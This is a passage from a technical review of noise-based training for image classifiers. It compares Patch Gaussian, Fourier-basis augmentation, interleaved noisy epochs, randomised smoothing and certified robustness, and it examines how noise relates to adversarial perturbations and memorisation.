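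The clean half of each batch, the fixed noise level and the start from a trained network all differed at once. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch, so the starting point matters. They didn't measure the effect of the clean images separately.

Rusak and colleagues also trained a small generator network to produce noise that caused as many classifier errors as possible, with a fixed total size and each pixel's noise drawn independently. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the typical norm needed to cause an error was 39 with Gaussian noise and 16 with the learned noise. They then trained the classifier and the generator against each other, which mostly improved robustness to pixel noise. The resulting classifier withstood Gaussian noise with a norm of 137, compared with 75 after Gaussian training, but its accuracy on non-noise corruptions was 47.7%, hardly better than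 the 47.1% from Gaussian training.

### Fixed or varied strength

The best fixed noise level in these experiments was about 0.5 on both ImageNet and MNIST, far higher than the maximum of 0.1 that Yin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

Rusak and colleagues conclude that a single well-chosen noise level is enough, and that varying the level worsens performance on non-noise corruptions. The table's results for the varied recipe only partly support this. The recipe uses the same five levels as the benchmark's Gaussian noise, which helps to explain why it did best on noise. All five are below 0.5, so its smaller gains on other corruptions may come from the weaker noise rather than the variation.

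A study of event cameras suggests the opposite. In *Learning from Noise*, Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak (2025) added false reports of brightness changes to the recordings, at random pixels and times. They trained some networks with a constant rate of one false report per pixel per second, and others with a new rate drawn at random for each example, sometimes zero.

Training with constant noise helped mainly when the test noise was close to the training level. For a convolutional network recognising cars, average accuracy over all test levels was 59% without noise training, 79% with constant noise and 92% with varied noise. The standard deviation across test levels was 16 points with constant noise and 0.4 with varied noise. The advantage of varied noise over constant noise was much smaller in some other cases. A transformer on a 101-class dataset averaged 66% without noise training, 68%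 with constant noise and 70% with varied noise. On recordings without added noise, training with varied noise lowered accuracy by at most about 1% on average compared with training on filtered recordings.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kowalczyk and colleagues trained their constant-noise networks only on examples with added noise, whereas half of the images in the fixed-level recipe of Rusak and colleagues were clean, so that recipe covers two noise levels, zero and 0.5. The event-camera study is therefore a reason to avoid training at a single noise level. Its evidence about photographs is indirect, since false events in a sparse recording are quite unlike grain spread over an image.

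### Noise in a patch

Another way to keep clean pixels in training is to add noise to only part of each image. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, aiming to combine the robustness from whole-image Gaussian noise with the accuracy gains possible with Cutout. Cutout paints a random square of each image in the dataset's average colour, which can raise accuracy on clean images but doesn't make models more robust to noise.

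Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise inside a random square:

1. Choose a centre anywhere in the image.
2. Place a square of width $W$ around it, cutting off whatever falls outside the image.
3. Draw a noise level between 0 and a maximum, usually 1.0.
4. Add noise of that level inside the square and clip the result.

When noise is added only inside a square, a very large square gives ordinary Gaussian noise. Very strong noise destroys everything inside the square, so the result resembles Cutout. On CIFAR-10, the chosen square was 25 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. With random centres, it covers about 40% of the image on average and never more than 61%, so at least 39% of every training image stays clean.

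The table compares the methods on a Wide ResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Corruption error excludes the three noise corruptions and is scaled so that the ordinary network scores 100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 corruption error | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 100 | 76.4% | 100 |
| Cutout | 96.8% | 118.5 | 76.2% | 100.5 |
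| Gaussian, whole image | 94.1% | 99.5 | 75.6% | 99.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 85.8 | 76.0% | 96.9 |

On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian improved both clean accuracy and robustness to corruptions other than noise. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy, so the claim in the paper's title doesn't quite hold for that network. The larger ResNet-200 kept its clean accuracy (78.7%, compared with 78.6% for ordinary training), and its corruption error excluding noise fell by about 7%. Patch Gaussian also slightly improved both ImageNet networks under fog and contrast changes, while whole-image noise slightly hurt them.

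For each method, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues picked the setting most robust to Gaussian noise among those that reached a minimum clean accuracy, 96.5% for the Wide ResNet and 76.0% for the ResNet-50. If no setting reached the minimum, they took the one with the highest clean accuracy. No whole-image noise setting reached it on either network, so the figures for that method come from a mild setting with a maximum σ of 0.1. Patch Gaussian's clean accuracy on ImageNet, 76.0%, equals the minimum. The rule is reasonable, but it partly determines the clean accuracies being compared.

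The benefit was clearer in object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. On clean images from COCO, a standard detection dataset, Patch Gaussian raised the usual score from 33.2 to 34.2, while whole-image noise lowered it to 29.3. On test images with noise at σ = 0.25, both methods scored 26.1, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training.

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues say their method, Patch Gaussian, keeps useful high-frequency information that whole-image noise discards. They measured how much the striped patterns used in Fourier heat maps changed the first layer's output, as well as the final error. With whole-image noise, the first layer responded little to high frequencies. With Patch Gaussian, it did respond to them, but high-frequency disturbances still caused relatively few errors. On images that contained only high frequencies, Patch Gaussian networks matched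 ordinary ones, while networks trained on whole-image noise did much worse.

These tests raised the maximum level of whole-image noise from 0.1 to 1.0 to make the effect easier to see. The higher level matches the noise inside the patches, which makes the comparison a fair test of placement, but it also makes whole-image noise look more destructive than the mild version in the table. The result makes sense because fine detail in the clean region still predicts the label, so training continues to reward the network for using it.

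It is unclear whether patches work better than a mixture of clean and noisy images. Rusak and colleagues list Patch Gaussian at 43.7% on the non-noise part of ImageNet-C, below the 47.1% for their own method. But they took the Patch Gaussian figure from the earlier paper, and the ordinary networks in the two studies already performed noticeably differently under fog. A fair comparison would need to apply both methods to the same starting network.

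### Single frequencies and mixtures

*Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio) introduces Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation, which adds one striped wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel. This disturbs only a few frequencies at a time, whereas white noise disturbs all of them at once. Because the method draws the frequency uniformly, low frequencies get a larger share of the disturbance than they do in white noise.

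The model trains on a striped and an unstriped version of each image, and the loss averages the two errors. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using their average and spread. The method keeps a separate average and spread for the striped images so that they don't distort the processing of unstriped ones.

The clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose from 75.6% to 76.5%, and its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 46.2%. A ResNet-18 lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 3 points on ImageNet-C. Much of the benefit depended on the separate treatment. When Vaish and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on striped images without it, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points and the ImageNet-C gain shrank to 0.4 points.

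The method roughly doubles the computation per training step, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. Fourier heat maps showed fewer errors, especially at middle and high frequencies, but this is to be expected because the heat-map test adds the same kind of stripes that the network trained on.

Other methods mix noise with several further techniques. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *NoisyMix*, begin with AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of an image. They then blend pairs of images and their labels, and add noise to the blend:

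$$\tilde x=(1+\sigma_1\xi_{\text{mult}})\odot\big(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x'\big)+\sigma_2\,\xi_{\text{add}}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two images, $\lambda$ is a random share, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the two $\xi$ terms are random noise. NoisyMix applies the same operation in hidden layers. The loss also penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and transformed images. Erichson and colleagues report accuracy more than 4% higher than AugMix on ImageNet-C, with similar clean accuracy. Since NoisyMix adds both blending and noise to AugMix, we can't tell from this figure how much the noise contributes.

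Other training images seem able to offset the weaknesses of noise. In a simpler mixture, Rusak and colleagues combined Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 with ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. Accuracy was 57% under fog and 53% under contrast changes, compared with 44% and 39% for noise alone and 47% and 43% for repainted images without noise. However, adding repainted images to training with learned noise lowered accuracy on clean images by one to two points.

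### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann and colleagues separate clean and noisy training in time. Their standard schedule has five clean epochs (full passes through the training set) followed by one in which every image gets noise. The sudden switch can make the gradients, which determine how far the weights move, much larger or smaller. During noisy epochs they therefore multiply each update by

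$$p=f\,\frac{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|g_{\text{noisy}}\|}$$

where $\|g_{\text{clean}}\|$ is the average size of the gradient in the last clean epoch and $\|g_{\text{noisy}}\|$ is its current size. With their usual $f=0.4$, noisy updates are about 40% as large as clean ones.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet. The table gives the percentage error with Gaussian noise. Mean corruption error here is a plain average, not a ratio to AlexNet's error.

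| Training | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Same, without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Interleaved, $f=0.4$ | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Interleaved, $f=1$ | 25.6 | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| Interleaved, $f=2$ | 26.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| Interleaved, no rescaling | 27.6 | 43.1 | 41.8 |
| Every second epoch noisy | 28.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Every epoch noisy | 43.4 | 50.7 | 51.9 |

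The standard schedule improved all three measures. Larger noisy updates further reduced corruption error but raised clean error. Beyond $f=1$, the error on non-noise corruptions barely changed, so the larger updates mainly improved robustness to noise. Impulse noise raised clean error less, to only 26.0% without rescaling.

These results contain a small inconsistency. The figures for $f=0.4$ are identical to those that Wiemann and colleagues list elsewhere for ten clean epochs per noisy one, but their entry for five clean epochs is 25.0% clean error and 46.3% corruption error. The method helped whichever figures are correct.

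Noise in every epoch sharply raised the error on clean images, to 43.4%. Yin and colleagues lost only about two points on CIFAR-10 with noise in every epoch, but their noise was mild and often close to zero. Wiemann and colleagues also used impulse noise on 65% of the pixels to compare seven schedules, including fading the noise out and switching once from clean to noisy data. Alternating noisy and clean epochs gave the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. They think the noisy epochs push training out of poor solutions, and the clean ones stop the network from forgetting fine distinctions.

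None of the seven schedules mixed clean and noisy images within each batch, which is how Rusak and colleagues trained. The experiments therefore show that occasional noise is better than constant heavy noise, but not that alternating clean and noisy epochs is better than spreading the same amount of noise evenly across batches.

Wiemann and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet. The last column gives error on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

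| Network and noise | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50, impulse | 25.1 | 87.3 | 61.8 |
| ViT, none | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
| ViT, Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| ViT, impulse | 20.0 | 67.7 | 54.7 |

The improvements are small but mostly consistent, and they usually persisted when Wiemann and colleagues added the noise to other methods such as AugMix. However, their corruption errors for ResNet-50 look wrong. Their network had an average error of 89.1% on ImageNet-C, and 82.6% even at the mildest severity, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues averaged about 61% with similar accuracy on clean images. The test images may have been processed differently. Until someone explains the gap, the ResNet-50 gains on ImageNet-C deserve little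 weight.

### Does the best noise depend on the architecture?

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 did better with impulse noise and ViT with Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a general difference between convolutional and attention-based networks, but their CIFAR-100 results fit that poorly. The Wide ResNet is also convolutional, yet Gaussian noise reduced its mean corruption error more than impulse noise did, both alone and combined with each of four other methods. Impulse noise gave a lower clean error in all five cases, but often by only 0.1 points, which is within the margin of error.

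The two ImageNet networks also differed in optimiser and length of training, and the two noises may have differed in effective strength. Any of these differences could produce an apparent preference.

The proposed explanation is that convolutional networks overfit to local pixel patterns, which impulse noise destroys, while transformers rely too much on large-scale features, which Gaussian noise weakens. The evidence is a set of maps for each network. The ResNet-50 maps are gradient saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. The ViT maps are attention maps, which show how strongly the final layer draws on each image patch. After noise training, the ResNet-50 maps spread over more of the object, while the ViT maps concentrated on it more sharply.

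Such maps can suggest this explanation but can't establish it. Wiemann and colleagues show only three images per network (one clean, one corrupted and one rendition). They compare each network before and after the additional training, but have no control network given the same additional training on clean images, so the extra training, rather than the noise, may have changed the maps.

The saliency maps also don't measure frequency sensitivity or overfitting. A map that covers a wider area doesn't imply sensitivity to lower image frequencies, because a network can respond to fine texture across a whole object. A map of a test image can't reveal overfitting, which shows up as a gap between performance on training images and on new ones. The maps show ResNet-50 only with impulse noise and ViT only with Gaussian noise, so they can't show whether either network would have changed differently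 with the other noise. Testing the explanation would take Fourier heat maps and training-test gaps for all four combinations of network and noise type, with noise of matched strength.

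## How far protection against random noise extends to adversarial perturbations

Training on noisy images gives a classifier some protection against adversarial perturbations, but much less than against random noise. Random noise tests how a model behaves on average around an image, whereas an attacker looks for the worst point nearby. A model can label 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly and still misclassify a point very close to the original.

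### From an error rate to a distance

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes robustness to random noise and to adversarial perturbations in terms of the error set, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to noise depends on how often noisy copies of an image land in this set, while adversarial robustness depends on the Euclidean distance, in pixel values, from the image to the nearest point in the set.

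If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate determines the distance. Suppose the boundary is a distance $d$ from the image. A noisy copy crosses it only if the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary exceeds $d$. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate is therefore $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and

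$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 from the original, more than 20 times as far. An adversarial perturbation can be this much smaller because all of it points towards the boundary, while nearly all of the random noise points in directions that don't affect the answer.

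| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest error | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Large gains in robustness to noise can therefore bring small gains in robustness to an attacker.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss while keeping it within an allowed distance of the original. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the formula's prediction.

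The formula can still be far off for a single image. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error was at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found an error at only 0.024.

A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, makes no assumption about the decision boundary. If a classifier has an error rate of $\mu$ under noise, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from a misclassified point. This limits robustness around the noisy copies but not around the clean image.

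### Noise training compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with deliberately chosen perturbations. At each step, an attack such as PGD looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the model trains on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Noise training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average loss around each image, while adversarial training adjusts them to minimise the worst loss that the attack can find with a perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$.

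On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues compared a noise-trained network with a publicly released adversarially trained one. Noise training alone moderately improved robustness to adversarial perturbations, but adversarial training improved it more. Both methods increased the noise level that the network tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. Compared with adversarial training, noise training had a larger effect on the noise level and a smaller effect on the distance.

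A network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 labelled only 77.5% of test images correctly at the same noise level. By the distance formula, an error rate this high implies that many images have adversarial errors nearby.

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more than noise training does. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about six points less than their noise-trained one. It scored 82.8% under shot noise, about ten points worse than the noise-trained network, and 77.0% under contrast changes, 20 points better. The two networks did about equally badly under fog.

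A network can resist small adversarial perturbations and still be less robust to random noise than an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations. Under noise with σ = 0.3, it scored 78.2%, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

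Testing with random noise can expose some ineffective adversarial defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published ImageNet defences that appeared to work only because they hid the gradients that attacks use. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### Randomised smoothing

Adding noise at test time as well can give a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, a base classifier $f$ labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the final answer:

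$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation this vote can withstand. If $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

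can change the answer of $g$. Take $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$ and σ = 0.25. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so $R=0.125\times2.56=0.32$. An attacker could change any 100 pixel values by 0.03 each without affecting the answer.

The proof uses a flat boundary too. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. With two classes, consider every base classifier that gives the right label to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The one that does worst on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and its share of right labels falls to

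$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the distance Ford and colleagues' formula gives for an error rate of $1-p_A$. Ford and colleagues use a flat boundary to approximate real networks. In Cohen and colleagues' analysis, a flat boundary is the worst case, so their guarantee holds for any base classifier. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and $f$ on its own may have errors much closer to the image.

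Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If the lower limit is not above one half, the method gives no answer. The largest radius it can certify, when all 100,000 copies get the same label, is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

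The theorem holds however $f$ was trained, but the radius is useful only if $f$ labels noisy copies of an image consistently. At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph is typically a Euclidean distance of about 97 from the original. The training data of a network trained on clean photographs contains nothing like this, and the network's predictions on noisy copies vary widely. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier with Gaussian noise at the level used for smoothing.

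Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured how noise training affects certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, noise training raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 52.7% on ImageNet.

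Other training methods can work better for smoothing than plain noise augmentation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that, on MNIST at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was 69.0% with standard smoothing and 95.0% with MACER, which trains the network to enlarge its certified radii directly.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

A separate denoiser can handle the noise instead of the classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an ordinary classifier with a diffusion model. The diffusion model has already been trained to remove noise from images, so the classifier needs no noise training. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the steps as adding Gaussian noise to the image, removing it with the diffusion model, and classifying the result.

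Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certify robustness without using noise. They built networks of up to two billion parameters whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. The gap between the top two class scores then gives a certified radius from a single pass, and the guarantee is deterministic because it involves no sampling.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. UCAN, a 2025 method, uses different noise strengths for different parts of the input. Its figures come from Lin and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.5.

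| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model (Carlini and colleagues) | 71 | – |
| UCAN (Lin and colleagues) | 58.9 | 50.1 |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | – | 22.4 |

The methods use different classifiers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the certification technique. The 2019 result came from a ResNet-50. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows Carlini and colleagues' set-up, uses a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. One version of its adaptive method did better than Carlini and colleagues' method at high noise levels (σ = 1.5 and 2.0).

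LipNeXt certified fewer images at radius 1 than smoothing did in 2019, and its clean accuracy was only 41.0%. It did better at radius 0.14, certifying 41.2% of ImageNet images and, with synthetic training data, 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images.

Lin and colleagues report high certified accuracy without noise training, but this result is doubtful. Their method assumes that the network is approximately linear around the clean image and calculates the effect of noise from that, instead of running the network on noisy copies. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it gives an accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero. When they ran a network trained without noise on noisy copies, the majority vote was right and confident enough to certify for only 8.4% of images. The approximation evidently fails at this noise level, so its radii are not guarantees for the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues define.

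All of these radii are small. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images.

Adversarial training remains the stronger practical defence. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note that certified methods often slow a model down considerably or withstand actual attacks less well than adversarially trained models do.

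### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Yin and colleagues attacked every test image with PGD and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. The perturbations that fooled an ordinary network had roughly equal energy at all frequencies, so, like Gaussian noise, they were high-frequency relative to photographs. Those that fooled an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum like that of natural images.

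The linear model, with output $\sum_k w_kx_k$, suggests why. Its most damaging perturbation of a given length is proportional to the weights $w$, so it has the same spectrum as the model's sensitivities. If training makes the model less sensitive to fine detail, the worst perturbation moves to lower frequencies but doesn't disappear.

Suppose a linear model for 32 by 32 images is equally sensitive to all 1,024 frequency cells and misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The nearest misclassified image is then 0.23 from the clean one. If the model loses all sensitivity outside the 81 lowest-frequency cells, while the clean image's score stays equally far from the decision threshold, the length of $w$ falls to 28% of its former value. The error rate under noise drops to less than one in a quadrillion. But the nearest misclassified image is still only 0.83 away, less than a sixth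 of the distance to a typical noisy copy, so a small low-frequency perturbation can still fool the model.

Several failed defences used JPEG compression to remove high frequencies, on the assumption that adversarial perturbations depend on them. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker can search among the lower frequencies instead, because the Fourier heat map of an ordinary network shows that it is vulnerable at nearly all frequencies. Noise training doesn't prevent this, since it doesn't reduce sensitivity at the lowest frequencies.

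More recently, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 using the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. They fixed the noise that the diffusion model adds when it extracts features, so that randomness could not make the classifier look more robust than it was. PGD perturbations against the classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against adversarially trained networks. The classifier also withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but much less well than an adversarially trained one.

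These features still helped as a supplement to adversarial training. When Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to match them, accuracy improved on both clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Noise shaped like an attack

White noise mostly points in directions an attacker would not use, so noise that imitates attacks might protect better. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. They measured how attacks changed the values in one hidden layer of a small convolutional network and calculated the covariance of those changes. They then added random noise with the same covariance to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

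With noise in the second layer and an attack of strength 0.10, accuracy was 54% when the noise had the full pattern of variances and correlations, 37% when it kept each unit's own variance but ignored correlations between units, and 26% when it was independent and equally strong in every unit. The total noise variance was the same in all three cases. The full pattern had no such advantage in the first layer, where it gave 49%, compared with 50% for equal, independent noise.

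Preble and colleagues also compared structured noise with Gaussian noise added to the input during both training and testing. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.45 protected about as well as structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, but less well against strong ones. Combining structured noise with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 worked better than using either alone.

Some of this robustness may be illusory, because noise at test time makes the gradients that most attacks use less reliable. Against Square attack, which does not use gradients, the full pattern helped only at the highest strengths. Testing with attacks that average gradients over many noise samples would show how much of the robustness is real.

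## Whether noise stops a classifier from memorising its training images

Noise can only stop a classifier from memorising details that the noise hides. At the usual strengths, it hides small differences between images but leaves every photograph easy to tell from the others, so a flexible enough classifier can still learn an arbitrary label for each one. Experiments with random labels suggest that noise and similar methods make learning these labels slower or harder, but few of the experiments used pixel noise, and none found that pixel noise makes memorisation impossible.

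### What noise can hide

Suppose a classifier must tell an image $x$ from the same image with a pattern $p$ added, when both are noisy and equally likely. The best method is to measure how far the noisy image lies from $x$ in the direction of $p$, and to answer "pattern" if that distance is more than half the pattern's length $a=\|p\|$. This puts a flat boundary halfway between the two images, so by the flat-boundary formula the error rate is

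$$\Phi\big(-a/2\sigma\big)$$

The table applies this to CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, and ignores clipping.

| Difference between the two images | Length $a$ | Error at σ = 0.1 | Error at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value changed by 0.1 | 0.1 | 31% | 46% |
| Every value changed by 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.3% | 29% |
| One pixel changed from black to white | 1.7 | almost 0 | 4% |
| Two unrelated photographs | about 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

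A change of 0.01 is invisible in any single value, but when every value in the image changes by that much, noise at σ = 0.1 hardly hides the difference. The figure of 20 for unrelated photographs comes from the standard deviation of CIFAR-10's pixel values, which is about 0.25. The squared difference between two unrelated values averages 2 × 0.25², or 0.125. Over 3,072 values that adds up to 384, and the square root of 384 is 19.6. At σ = 0.1, the chance of confusing two such photographs is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

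Noise can prevent one narrow kind of memorisation. If a training set contains two nearly identical copies of a photograph with different labels, a network trained without noise could fit both labels by using a tiny difference between the copies. With enough noise it can't, because it can no longer tell from a single noisy image which copy that image came from.

Drawing new noise on every pass doesn't necessarily stop a model from storing an image's pixels, because the noise averages out. Each time a linear classifier trains on a noisy image, it adds a multiple of that image to its weights. After 200 passes at σ = 0.1, the noise in the average of those copies has a standard deviation of 0.007, less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The weights can therefore contain a fairly precise trace of the clean image, including faint details that the noise makes less useful for predicting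 the label of a noisy copy.

### The ideal noise-trained classifier

The next step is to find the classifier that minimises the noisy loss on a finite training set. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) describes Gaussian noise augmentation as replacing each training point with a Gaussian cloud that carries the same label. If $q_c(z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ for a noisy image $z$, the average cross-entropy over $n$ clouds is

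$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int g_\sigma(z-x_i)\,\log q_{y_i}(z)\,dz$$

A completely flexible classifier can choose its probabilities separately for every $z$. Collect the terms for each class in

$$W_c(z)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\exp\!\big(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)$$

The task at each $z$ is then to minimise $-\sum_c W_c\log q_c$, with the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivatives to zero, with a multiplier for that constraint, makes each $q_c$ proportional to $W_c$:

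$$q_c(z)=\frac{W_c(z)}{\sum_{k}W_k(z)}$$

This is the kernel average that minimises squared error, written as class probabilities. *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) derives the same kind of average, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, differently. It places a bell curve on every training example to estimate how inputs and outputs are distributed together, then calculates the average output for a given input.

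The formula contains every training image and label, so the ideal classifier stores the whole training set. The noise only spreads each label over a neighbourhood around its image, and at σ = 0.1 these neighbourhoods barely overlap. If a new image lies 15.0 from one training image and 15.2 from another, the squared distances differ by 6.04. Dividing by $2\sigma^2=0.02$ gives 302, so the nearer image gets $e^{302}$ times as much weight. In practice, the ideal classifier therefore copies the label of the nearest training image. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) gives nearest-neighbour classification as its standard example of a memorising algorithm.

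Labels start to mix only under extreme noise. A noisy copy of a photograph is closer to a particular unrelated photograph than to the original with probability $\Phi(-10/\sigma)$. With 50,000 training images, the expected number of unrelated photographs closer than the original reaches one at σ ≈ 2.4, more than twice the full range from black to white. Some pairs of photographs are much more alike than average, and their labels mix at lower noise levels.

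In practice, networks trained with noise generalise far better than a nearest-neighbour rule, so they don't implement that rule everywhere. How far a network fits labels individually depends on its architecture and training, and has to be measured experimentally.

### Random labels and random pixels

In their random-label study, Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of the images, using either the same random order for every image or a different one for each. The networks fitted the training set in both cases, and they also fitted images of pure noise that stayed the same on every pass.

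Ordinary regularisation did not reliably stop networks from memorising random labels. On ImageNet, an Inception network with regularisers still fitted about 90% of them. On CIFAR-10, a smaller Inception network and simple fully connected networks fitted all of them despite weight decay, a penalty on large weights. AlexNet with weight decay, however, did not converge on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of why such networks generalise, likewise reports that networks with regularisers still fitted random data extremely well in most cases.

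None of these regularisers was pixel noise, so the experiments don't directly test it. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) states more broadly that dropout, weight decay and data augmentation do not completely prevent networks from memorising labels, but its experiment, in which 80% of the labels were wrong, covers only dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step.

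A memorised label doesn't depend on an exact match of pixels, even when a network trains without augmentation. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes networks that learned two-class labels for images of pure Gaussian noise. The test images included copies of the training images with 5% or 10% of their values shuffled. The networks had learned random structure that survived in these copies, but their accuracy on new noise images stayed near 50%, which is chance. Training with noise encourages this same tolerance of small changes to an image.

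### Input noise compared with other regularisers

Arpit and colleagues did test input noise. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones, and repeated this for each setting of several regularisers:

- Gaussian noise on the input, with a standard deviation from 0 to 5
- Gaussian noise in the hidden layers, from 0 to 0.3
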